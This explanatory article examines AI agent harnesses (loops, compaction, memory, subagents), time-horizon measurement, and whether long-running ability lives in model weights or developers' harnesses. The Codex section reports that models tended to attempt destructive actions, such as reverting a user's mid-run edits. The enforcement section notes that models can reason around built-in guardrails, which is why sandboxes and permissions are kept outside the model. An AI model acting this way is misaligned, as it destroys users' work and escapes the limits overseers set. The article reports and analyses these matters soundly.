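# Developer-built agent harnesses, agentic training and the source of longer-running AI agents

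## What an agent harness is and how it lengthens an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model running inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, selects the text it receives, carries out its actions and controls whether the run continues. Each call to the model turns one piece of text into another, and the harness calls it repeatedly, so an agent can spend an afternoon repairing a program instead of answering one question about it. In 2023, most harnesses came from people who had no part in training the models inside them. AI developers have since released their own harnesses and trained models on long runs of tool use. When agents work for longer than they used to, the gain may therefore come from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the developer's harness, or both. The source matters because whoever controls the part that keeps a run going can change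 it, withhold it or switch it off.

The word "harness" comes from horse tack. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), software testers borrowed it for the code that runs their tests, and machine-learning researchers for the programs that score models on benchmarks. Both kinds observe a system from outside, whereas an agent harness acts during the work. De Macedo sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Some papers call an agent harness a "scaffold".

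### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control then goes back to the user. An ordinary chatbot reply is the simplest case of this cycle, with one query to the model and no tool calls.

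*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) formally defines a harness as a triple of procedures, h = (C, U, T), and an agent as the pair (m, h), where m is the model. At step t, C builds a context c from the current state s; m samples an action a given c; and U executes a, collects the result and updates the state. The loop runs for as long as T, the stopping procedure, returns 0. The model's weights are used to sample actions and in any side calls U makes to the same model, for instance to summarise the history, while the rest of the agent is ordinary software.

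Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the labour between model and harness. The model supplies language understanding, reasoning, planning and proposals for action, while the harness builds the context, executes the proposals, stores the state and checks for failures. The two overlap in deciding when to stop. The stopping condition, T, belongs to the harness, but it is usually met because the model has stopped calling tools, so the tendency to keep working comes from the model's weights. That tendency can be weak. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, classified 32 failed runs of OpenAI's o1 model and found that in 16 the agent had abandoned the task too early.

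A harness can keep a model working when it would otherwise stop too early. It can run a test suite and return the model to work until the tests pass. Anthropic warns in its glossary for the Claude Code harness that without such a check "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself." A harness can also end a run early; Wang and colleagues, for instance, gave each of their runs one hour. A loop with no explicit control can cycle forever, run up costs through endless tool calls or keep spawning more agents, which is why *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats limits on termination, recursion and resources as what a harness adds to a bare loop.

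### Why a context window ends a run

A model keeps no state between calls, so at each step the harness has to supply everything the model should take into account: the instructions, the request, and the earlier tool calls and their results. The prompt therefore grows with every step, but the context window limits how long it can get. The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a model can take into account at once, and it has to hold the output as well as the input. Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Larger windows postpone the problem, but even the 1,047,576 tokens of GPT-4.1 can run out, according to *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on building agents for internal company use. The agent then has to give up or shrink its history.

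A model's output gets worse before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens rises. Anthropic gives two reasons for this. The transformer, the architecture behind these models, relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens and spreads the model's attention thin. Training data also contain more short sequences than long ones, so models have had less practice with dependencies that span a long context. Developers can address the second problem in training.

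Harness builders have three main ways round the limit, and each leaves some of the work to the model.

In compaction, the harness has the model summarise the conversation once the token count passes some threshold, then replaces the history with the summary so that the run can continue in a fresh window. Users of an early version of Codex had to type a command to trigger this, but the current version does it automatically. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later, and notes in its Claude Code glossary that instructions a user gave only in conversation may be lost. A gentler variant deletes only old tool results.

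Persistent memory consists of notes that the agent writes as it works and loads again later. The notes are kept outside the context window, usually in files, so they remain after compaction and after the session ends. They use few tokens, but their usefulness depends on how well the model chooses what to write down.

A subagent is a separate model run, with its own context, that an agent starts to do part of its task. It might use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, which keeps the dead ends out of the main agent's context. The gain can be small. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports a 2.8% improvement over the best single-agent runs for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches.

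A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how compaction lengthens a run. Suppose an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens and adds 4,000 tokens per step, so the window is full after 50 steps. If the harness then compacts the history into a summary of 20,000 tokens, the 180,000 tokens left are enough for 45 more steps. Each later compaction allows another 45, so ten compactions bring the total to 50 + 10 × 45 = 500 steps. Subagents lengthen the run further. A search that would have taken the main agent ten steps and added 40,000 tokens to its window might add only 2,000 if a subagent does it.

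At step 500, the model's context contains only the last 45 steps in full. Earlier steps are covered only by the agent's notes and by the tenth in a series of summaries, each built on the one before. A window of 2 million tokens would hold all 500 steps without a summary, but the model would need to recall them reliably over that length. In both cases the agent runs ten times as long but does not necessarily get ten times as much work done.

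### Time horizon and run length

The best-known measure of how long agents can work is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. The researchers timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve in which the chance of success is σ(β(log h − log t)). Here t is the time the task takes a person, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

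According to the FAQ on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not how long an agent can act on its own. o3's 110-minute figure therefore doesn't mean it can work alone for 110 minutes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split them among a thousand workers. A task that counts as long is more like debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new fault. Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

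Run length, the other quantity, is how long an agent works, measured in clock time, steps or tokens. Compaction and looser limits increase it directly, but they increase the time horizon only if the agent makes good use of the extra steps.

Claude's attempts at the video game Pokémon Red in early 2025 show that an agent can work for a long time without making much progress. The harness had a knowledge base, a second copy of Claude that criticised the notes in it, and tools for playing the game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that Claude once took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave near the start, while humans take an average of 26 hours to play the entire game. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Claude deleted all its notes on the cave in a later attempt because it wrongly believed it had got through. Another run ended in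 an endless loop of bad decisions. The harness kept Claude playing for days and gave it somewhere to store what it learned, but could not make it keep the right notes.

A later Claude did finish the game. The essay *On getting unstuck* credits some of that to better tools, such as the ability to save a screenshot for later, and a lot of it to the model being smarter and better at managing its tasks. This is one observer's impression, and the model and its tools both changed, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

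METR's figures have a related limit. Before each evaluation, its staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for the model, sometimes a plain research loop and sometimes Claude Code or Codex. The time horizon they publish therefore measures the model and harness together. A rising curve is good evidence that agents have improved at long tasks, but on its own it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the model or the harness.

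### From outside-built loops to developers' products

The loop is older than any of the developers' products. In late 2022, academic and Google researchers published ReAct, a pattern in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. In March 2023, the independent developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and let it pursue a goal through steps it chose itself. Models that year used such loops poorly. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and found that in 12 the agent kept repeating actions that had already failed. For o1, a year later, the count was 2 of 32 failed runs. The samples are small and o1's failures came on harder tasks, but the drop is large and fits their wider finding that newer models adapt better to their mistakes.

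In 2024, a group at Princeton studied the harness itself with SWE-agent, which gave a model commands for viewing and editing code that were designed around what language models handle well. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first empirical demonstration that interface design matters, because changing the interface but not the model substantially raised scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects.

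In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released first-party harnesses, meaning that the company that trained the model also built and shipped the software around it. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January. Anthropic released Claude Code, which works in a programmer's terminal, as a research preview in February, and OpenAI released the Codex command-line tool in April. Anthropic's glossary distinguishes the harness from the model: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

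According to The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*, OpenAI then trained codex-1, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on long coding sessions that match the workflow of its Codex product. Outside harnesses remained in use, however. *ClawGym II* (2026) lists the open-source OpenClaw beside Claude Code and Codex as a mature harness, with built-in context management, subagents and failure recovery, which hand-written ReAct-type loops mostly lacked.

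### Three separate claims

People who say that long-running ability is "moving into the model" often mean several things at once. It helps to pull them apart:

1. The weights claim: the ability to sustain a long run is moving out of harness code and into the model's weights.
2. The product claim: that ability is moving into first-party harnesses.
3. The operator claim: outside operators, the people and firms that run another company's model in a harness of their own or a third party's, matter less than they did.

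Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If training teaches a model to write good summaries, keep useful notes and stop when the task is done, and those skills carry over to any harness, the weights claim is true. Outside operators are then better off, because they can do with a short script what once took a team of engineers. If the weights stay the same and a developer builds better compaction and recovery into its own product, the product claim is true and the weights claim is false. An outsider who copies the design gets the same benefit.

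The hard case lies between those two. *ClawGym II* points out that the model and the harness jointly determine the trajectory, the full record of a run. A developer that rewards a model for the outcome of such runs is therefore rewarding it for working well with one particular set of tools, prompts and summaries. The skill would be in the weights but would show fully only in the developer's product. The weights claim and the product claim would then both be true, and outside operators would get weaker performance from the same model.

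Even that would not establish the operator claim, because a firm that replaces its own harness with Claude Code may still choose the tasks, grant the permissions, set the budget and stop the run. How much outside operators matter depends on who holds those powers as well as on whose code runs the loop.

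## Arguments for and against long-run ability moving into the model

Engineers who build agents disagree about whether long-run ability is moving into the model. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) calls the two camps "Big Model" and "Big Harness", and points out that the first sells models and the second sells harnesses. Boris Cherny, whose team builds Claude Code, is in the Big Model camp. The newsletter quotes him describing the product as "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model" and saying that what sets it apart is all in the model. For the Big Harness camp, it quotes Jerry Liu, who runs the agent-software firm LlamaIndex, as saying "The Model Harness is Everything."

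### General learning against hand-written rules

The argument that models will absorb their harnesses starts from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that throughout the history of AI, general methods given more computing power have kept overtaking systems into which researchers wrote their own knowledge. A harness contains a lot of this kind of knowledge. For instance, an engineer who sees a model lose track of its task might add a rule that makes it write a plan first.

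Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, points out that engineers used to chain together many calls to GPT-4o to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, could then do this when given only the question, and in many ways chaining calls made their results worse. Brown expects the scaffolds that people now build around reasoning models to become unnecessary too.

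McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes this as a cycle. A developer trains a model inside a harness, the model absorbs some of what the harness did, engineers delete the parts of the harness that are no longer needed, and training moves on to the next thing the model can't do. He cites Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said his team had recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. McAteer expects memory, tool choice and the coordination of several agents to be among the next things models absorb.

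He also explains why a harness alone could not get agents through long tasks in 2023. Running a model in a loop works only if the model is already reliable at each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

For long-run ability to move into the model, training would have to reduce errors as much as a harness does. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance at each step of making an error that ruins the task unless it is repaired. Without repairs, its chance of success falls to one half after about 14 steps. Training that cuts the error rate to 1% raises that to about 69 steps. A harness that catches four in five errors and gets the model to repair them has the same effect without any training.

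Now put the better model in that harness. If the harness still catches four errors in five, the error rate drops to 0.2% and the agent reaches 346 steps, so the harness is worth a factor of five, just as it was before. If training removed exactly the errors that the harness used to catch, the agent stays at 69 steps and engineers can delete the check. A better model is therefore not enough for absorption. Training has to remove the same errors as the harness. (The error rates are invented, and real errors tend to come in clusters.)

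Deleted harness code is weaker evidence than it seems that long-run ability is moving into the model. An Anthropic engineer, writing about harnesses for building whole applications, observes that every component encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone. That assumption may become outdated as models improve, but it may also have been wrong from the start. An 80% cut to a system prompt could therefore mean either that the model improved or that the deleted instructions were never needed.

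The same engineer's better example is "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up its work early as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the window entirely and started a fresh agent with handoff notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, and the engineer dropped the resets. The new model largely removed a specific weakness and, with it, the need for a workaround in the harness. This is still one developer's account of its own models, without a controlled comparison.

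The engineer's first attempt to simplify the harness failed to match the original performance and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the code that divided the work into short sprints, and the model that wrote the application still ran coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept a planning agent and a separate evaluating agent. The evaluator had become unnecessary for tasks the new model could do alone, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

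One argument against the idea that long-run ability is moving into the model is that better models make richer harnesses worth building. The engineer thinks the set of useful harness designs changes as models improve but does not shrink. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, also expect harnesses to stay important or become more so. They think it less likely that future models will make whatever tools they need on the spot. They describe this as a personal view, and the public leaderboard data behind their post don't go back far enough to show a trend.

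A result from Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* shows how both sides could be partly right. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude got better at choosing what to remember, which would mean the skill is in the weights. But that improvement also seems to have made the compaction machinery more useful. People use "absorption" both for a model learning to do without part of its harness and for a model learning to use that part well, but developers can remove the part only in the first case.

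Noam Brown's precedent has a similar limit. Reasoning is text that a model produces, so training could move all of it into the weights. The harness for a long run includes both decisions, such as when to save a note or what to keep in a summary, and facilities, such as the disk that stores the note. Training can improve the decisions, but the model will still need facilities like the disk.

### Training the model and the harness together

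A different argument supports the weights claim and the product claim at once. Agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of many-step runs with tools, raises

J(m, h) = E[R(τ)],

the expected reward R over the trajectories τ that model m produces in harness h. Training directly improves J only for the harness the developer trains in. If customers use that harness too, the model meets the tool formats, error messages and summaries it practised on. In someone else's harness, the editing tool may expect different arguments, or the summaries may leave out something the model has learned to rely on.

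Any advantage a model has in its own harness should grow with the length of the task, because small mismatches with another harness add up over more steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails on 1% of steps in its own harness and 2% in another. It would complete 90% of ten-step tasks in its own harness and 82% in the other. On fifty-step tasks, those rates would fall to 61% and 36%.

Gundlach and colleagues add that a developer can work on the model and the harness together, while an outside operator can change only the harness. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, and can adjust Claude Code to suit strengths that only Anthropic can study using the model's internals. They speculate that this would favour large developers. Models might become so closely fitted to the first-party harness that they work poorly elsewhere, and a new Claude could make another firm's harness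 perform worse. They compare this to Apple's ability to favour its own applications in its App Store.

They acknowledge that their data show only that Claude Code does exceptionally well with Claude models on one benchmark, not that Anthropic already benefits from joint optimisation. They also describe the opposite possibility, in which good harnesses are cheap and let inexpensive models compete with the best ones. They think concentration is more likely, partly because they expect harnesses to become expensive to optimise and to help costly models most.

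The argument from training conditions is weakened by the fact that a developer doesn't have to train in only one harness. It could train in twenty, with different tools and prompts, and teach the model to cope with unfamiliar ones. The model's skill would then carry over to other harnesses, and its advantage in the developer's own would be small. A developer that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to do this, because many of its customers run their own harnesses. *The best way to define a harness is as a “situated agent” (2026)* says that Meta trained its Muse Spark model to know its harness, and that other developers do the same without writing about it. Even if so, a model that knows one harness well may still work well in others.

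Firms other than the developer can also change both the model and the harness in some cases. Gundlach and colleagues mention the prohibitive cost of training a foundation model from scratch in a private harness, but a firm can download the weights of an open-weight model and continue training it in its own harness. It can't retrain Claude or GPT that way without the developer's cooperation.

Finally, a first-party harness has to serve all users. An outside operator can build for one codebase or one kind of task, and may gain more from that than it loses by using a harness the model wasn't trained with. The essay *Agent Harness Engineering* accepts that training couples a model to its harness, but reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. However, a harness tuned to a benchmark may be good at little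 else, as Gundlach and colleagues warn about the specialist harnesses in their data.

### What the weights cannot hold

According to the enforcement argument, capabilities may move into the model but the limits on them cannot. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering: Why better models need stronger harnesses*, an article for Red Hat's developer site, assigns permissions, sandboxing (confining a program to an isolated part of a machine) and policy to infrastructure. Red Hat, which sells software for running such infrastructure, argues elsewhere that a model can reason its way around guardrails built into it, so the kernel, the core of the operating system, should enforce the boundaries instead.

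Training a model to refuse an action makes the action unlikely in the contexts the training covered, but not impossible. Over hundreds of steps, an agent also meets contexts that nobody tried. A sandbox with no route to the internet keeps the agent offline however the model was trained, provided the sandbox has no security flaw.

Other parts of a harness stay outside the weights for simpler reasons. A model keeps no state between calls, so information from step 40 reaches step 400 only through the context or storage. Permission to spend money or delete a database is set on an account outside the model, and the model can only output a request to use it. Other software must enforce a time limit to stop a model that would otherwise continue.

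McAteer, the strongest advocate here of moving abilities into the model, agrees that permissions should stay outside it. He thinks permissions absorbed into the model would no longer constrain it. He expects the harness to remain as the place where an agent asks for human attention and approval.

Some of the judgement behind enforcement can still move into a model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode uses a second copy of Claude to judge whether each command is safe. That judgement comes from the model's weights, but in a separate run from the one that proposed the command, and the harness still has to act on it.

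Storage lengthens agent runs, but permissions, sandboxes and time limits mostly restrict what agents may do or cut their runs short. The argument is therefore compatible with the weights claim. It is more relevant to the operator claim, because somebody has to set the limits, but it does not establish who. A developer could host the sandbox, write the default permissions and choose the time limit, leaving an outside operator with only a settings page. Thoughtworks' *The harness is a product* suggests that very few organisations have a named person accountable for their harness.

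### Shared protocols and interchangeable models

If any model works in any harness, joint training does little to keep a developer's customers from switching to competitors. *The Former Monopoly of Convenience* argues that coding agents reached roughly this point in the first half of 2026. More than thirty coding harnesses came out and converged on shared conventions: the Model Context Protocol for connecting tools, a standard file for project instructions, and a common format for requests to models. OpenCode, an open-source harness, connects to more than 75 model providers. Users can replace GPT-5.5 with a cheaper model by changing one line of configuration.

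On this view, customers used to pay extra for a model and harness sold together because changing provider meant rebuilding their workflow. Once customers can switch without rebuilding, models compete on price and output quality, while harnesses compete on how they manage context and how much they let an agent do alone. Value moves to the harness layer, but not specifically to first-party harnesses.

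However, a protocol determines whether a model can receive a tool's description, and has little bearing on how well the model will use the tool. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that many harness improvements fail to transfer between models, and sometimes reduce performance with a newer version of the same model. Model families differ in the tools they prefer, how they interpret feedback and how sensitive they are to context. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, even found pairs of harnesses that reversed the ranking of Claude and GPT on the same tasks. A one-line change can therefore cause many runs to fail.

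*The Former Monopoly of Convenience* relies on the popularity of LongCat-2.0, a model that developers used heavily under an alias before they knew who had made it. That use shows that developers will switch models for the right price, but not whether the model does equally well in every harness.

Switching harnesses can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to performance. *The best way to define a harness is as a “situated agent”* notes that one programmer can easily move from Claude Code to Codex, but an organisation that has built its policies and working arrangements around a harness will find it hard to switch. A first-party harness could therefore keep its customers even if it gave its own model no advantage.

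### A test with four scores

Much of this disagreement comes down to quantities that experiments can measure. Let S(m, h) be the success rate of model m in harness h, on the same tasks and with the same budget throughout. The harness effect for a model is what it gains when harness h₁ replaces harness h₀:

E(m) = S(m, h₁) − S(m, h₀).

The interaction is the difference between two models' harness effects:

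I = E(m₁) − E(m₀).

If I is zero, the harness adds the same number of percentage points to both models. The numbers in the table are invented and come from the earlier example of a harness that catches four errors in five. All tasks take 20 steps. The older model makes a fatal error on 5% of steps and the newer one on 1%.

| Invented success rates | Plain loop, h₀ | Checking harness, h₁ | Harness effect |
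|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, m₀ | 36% | 82% | +46 points |
| Newer model, m₁ | 82% | 96% | +14 points |

The interaction is 14 − 46 = −32 points. Nothing has been absorbed, because in this example the harness multiplies the length of task that each model can manage by five, but the result could be mistaken for strong evidence of absorption. The effect shrank because the newer model had little room left to improve. With 100-step tasks, the harness would raise the older model from 1% to 37% and the newer one from 37% to 82%. The harness effects would be 36 and 45 points, and the interaction would be +9. If the newer model had absorbed the check, its harness effect would be zero at both lengths.

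A test of absorption therefore needs tasks of several lengths, or at least a scale that accounts for the 100% ceiling on success rates. Gundlach and colleagues convert success rates to log-odds, log(S/(1 − S)), which gives a gain near 100% more weight than an equal gain near 50%. The choice of measure can also change the result in real data. Across ten models in *Harness-Bench (2026)*, higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relationship on another (+0.16).

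A test for joint training should use models from two developers and run each model in both developers' harnesses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developer A's model scores 60% in A's harness and 50% in B's, while B's model scores 55% in A's and 58% in B's. Switching from B's harness to A's raises the score of A's model by 10 points and lowers that of B's model by 3. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 13 points, which equals the sum of each model's advantage in its own developer's harness.

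Looking only at A's model would be misleading, because if A's harness were simply better, it might raise B's model by 10 points as well, and the interaction would then be zero. A positive interaction doesn't prove that training caused it either, since engineers can fit a harness to a finished model by hand. Separating the two explanations takes an experiment that trains the same starting model in different harnesses.

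Wang and colleagues define the interaction for larger grids as what remains of a model-harness pair's score after subtracting the overall mean, the model's average effect and the harness's average effect. In a two-by-two grid, this remainder is I/4 or −I/4 in every cell. In larger grids, it depends on which other models are included. When *Harness-Bench* left out one model, the remainder for a pairing that involved another model fell from 4.62 points to 1.92. The choice of harnesses also matters. In *HarnessOpt-Bench (2026)*, which tests how well models improve harnesses, more capable models appeared more sensitive to their harness when only the shared harnesses were compared. This pattern disappeared when the comparison included each model's native harness.

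Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. With 100 independent tasks in each cell and success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a harness effect and 10 for an interaction. Running the same tasks in all four cells usually helps, but small studies will still miss modest effects. Before any scored run, Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, recorded the hypotheses that a native advantage exists, differs between vendors, and concentrates in certain kinds of task. The plan could detect an average advantage of 8 to 10 points, but a later cut in repeated runs raised the smallest detectable advantage to about 12.

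The views predict different results:

- Absorption predicts that harness effects shrink with newer models, at every task length where there is room to improve. The rich harness has to stay the same across generations for this test. If better models reward richer harnesses, last year's harness may lose its value while the best new design adds as much as ever, so testing that idea means building a new harness for each generation.
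- Joint training predicts an advantage for native pairings and a positive interaction between developers, probably larger on longer tasks.
- Interchangeability predicts neither a native advantage nor a strong interaction. Harness effects could still be large, as long as they are about the same for every model.

No prediction about S follows from the enforcement argument, because a model could succeed at every task and still need storage, a list of permissions and a time limit. Evidence on enforcement has to come from cases where a limit held or failed.

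## What developers say they built and trained

Only a developer knows what it rewarded its models for in training, so the public evidence on joint training starts with what OpenAI and Anthropic have written about their own agents. Both describe their harnesses in detail but have published far less about training. The clearest statement about training covers one OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Operator

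Operator worked in a web browser that ran on OpenAI's servers. The harness sent the model a screenshot, the model returned a mouse or keyboard action, and the harness carried it out and took another screenshot. This repeated until the model judged the task finished or needed the user to do something, such as log in or approve an order. OpenAI trained a model for Operator, called Computer-Using Agent, by adding reinforcement learning to GPT-4o's vision abilities. This was an early case of a developer training a model for a harness it also shipped, but OpenAI described the training as a way to teach the model to operate screens and made no claim about work across several context windows.

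In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator with its deep research tool to make ChatGPT agent, and it closed the Operator site soon afterwards. By then OpenAI had also offered the model behind Operator through its API, which lets other companies' software call the model, so those companies could build their own browser harnesses.

### Claude Code

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that as the context window fills, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code. Users can protect other instructions by writing them in a file called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the harness adds this file to every request, so compaction can't remove it. If a single file or command output is so large that it refills the window right after each summary, Claude Code stops compacting after a few attempts and shows an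 error instead of looping.

The CLAUDE.md file also serves as persistent memory, alongside "auto memory", notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. The harness loads both at the start of each session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto-memory file, whichever comes first. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these notes as context rather than enforced rules. To be sure of blocking an action, a user has to write a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call.

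Claude decides when to hand work to a subagent by reading a short description of each one. A built-in subagent called Explore searches a codebase with read-only tools and returns a summary. Subagents can start further subagents up to a depth limit, and users can set a turn limit, compaction setting and model for each subagent. Anthropic notes that when the main conversation uses its Fable model, Explore often runs on Opus. A long run in Claude Code can therefore depend on the weights of more than one model. An experimental feature, off by default, coordinates several independent sessions through a shared task list.

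By default, the loop has no cap on turns or spending, but a person at the keyboard can interrupt it at any point. For longer jobs, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the /goal command, which lets the user set a completion condition. After each turn, a second model checks whether the condition is met, and if it isn't, the harness starts another turn. The goal clears when the condition is met, when the second model judges it impossible, or when Claude hits an error the user has to fix. Anthropic suggests the command for work with a verifiable end, such as moving a program to a new interface until everything compiles and the tests pass.

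With the /goal command, a separate model decides when the model doing the work should stop, so stopping still depends on judgement learned in training.

Anthropic's documentation of these features doesn't include a comparable account of how the company trained Claude to use them. On some models, Claude Code leaves out the tools for keeping a task list unless a developer asks for them, which may be a sign that the models and harness have changed together. If those are the newer models, the tools may no longer be necessary, but *How the agent loop works* doesn't explain why they are left out.

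### Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Codex also has a local memory store. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), Codex fills the store by processing past chats in the background, if the user has enabled it.

Codex also confines the agent by default. In OpenAI's cloud, each agent works in an isolated container. On a user's own computer, the operating system restricts it to editing files in the current project. Network access is off in both cases unless the user allows it. This can limit how far a run gets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) notes that an agent may need to download a software package that the user forgot to install.

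OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. This was the first clear public claim that a developer had trained a model to use the harness features that lengthen its runs. OpenAI said the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in one task and had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

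The 24-hour figure is a run length. OpenAI did not report how many runs lasted that long, how many succeeded or how much time the same work would take a person, so the figure can't be compared with METR's time horizons.

OpenAI says it trained the model on real software work, such as writing and reviewing proposed changes to code, and on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the Codex command-line tool. It also says Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during a run. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them.

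This is good evidence that OpenAI trained the model on runs that resembled how people use Codex. But the evidence is about respecting a user's edits, and OpenAI gives no similar detail about how it trained the model for compaction.

OpenAI recommended its Codex models "only for agentic coding tasks in Codex or Codex-like environments." Because OpenAI was contrasting these models with the general-purpose GPT-5.1, the advice may mostly mean that people should not use a coding model for ordinary conversation. It could also be a warning that the model works worse in an unfamiliar harness, as the joint-training argument implies, although "Codex-like" could include an outside operator's harness. Outsiders couldn't test the model in other harnesses at launch, because OpenAI released it in Codex first and promised API access later.

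OpenAI published scores for the new model and its predecessor on three benchmarks: SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance software jobs, and the bug-fixing and command-line tests described earlier.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1-Codex, high effort | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extra high effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% | +4.2 points |
| SWE-Lancer | 66.3% | 79.9% | +13.6 points |
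| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% | +5.3 points |

These gains don't show how much compaction helped, because OpenAI changed several other things at the same time. It built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an updated reasoning model, gave it new training on coding, and ran it at a new effort setting that lets the model think for longer before it answers. Any of these changes could have raised the scores without compaction. OpenAI had compaction switched on, but the feature would never have started in a run that finished within one context window, and OpenAI did not report how many runs filled one.

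One comparison holds the effort setting fixed. OpenAI says that at medium effort on SWE-bench Verified, the new model beat the old one while using 30% fewer thinking tokens. Extra effort therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the better result could still come from the updated base model or the coding training. The 4.2-point gain in the table amounts to 21 more solved tasks out of 500, a modest difference given how many causes could have contributed.

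OpenAI could have measured what training for compaction contributed by running the four-score test on two copies of the same model, only one of them trained for compaction, with the feature on and off. The tasks would have to be long enough to fill several context windows. OpenAI's statement that it trained the model for compaction is first-hand evidence of what the company did, but without this comparison, the benchmark scores provide little evidence of how much the training helped.

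In December 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5.2-Codex as better at long work through compaction. Compaction then spread beyond the Codex line. The examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction* use GPT-5.3-Codex and the general-purpose GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Compact conversation* uses GPT-6 Astra. These API examples don't show how OpenAI trained the models, so they aren't evidence that each model learned the skill in the same way.

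### Anthropic's harnesses for long runs

Anthropic's engineers have written more about what happens to a harness when a new model arrives. In November 2025 they described a harness for software projects too long for one context window. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, agents had lost their memory between sessions, so they left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too soon.

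The November harness began with an agent that set up a list of features, a progress file and a code repository. In each later session, a coding agent read these files, made some progress on the project and left the code in a clean state for the next session. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference for people who build with AI models, the team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because the particular models it used were less likely to overwrite JSON than a Markdown text file.

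In March 2026, Anthropic published engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of building whole applications, discussed earlier. In his harness, a planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, which users of the November harness had to provide themselves. He did not let the planner make detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake would have affected everything built on it. A generator then wrote the application one feature at a time, in stretches of work called sprints. An evaluator opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and sent failed work back with a list of faults.

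Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, which gave the evaluator something definite to check. The agreement for one sprint had 27 criteria.

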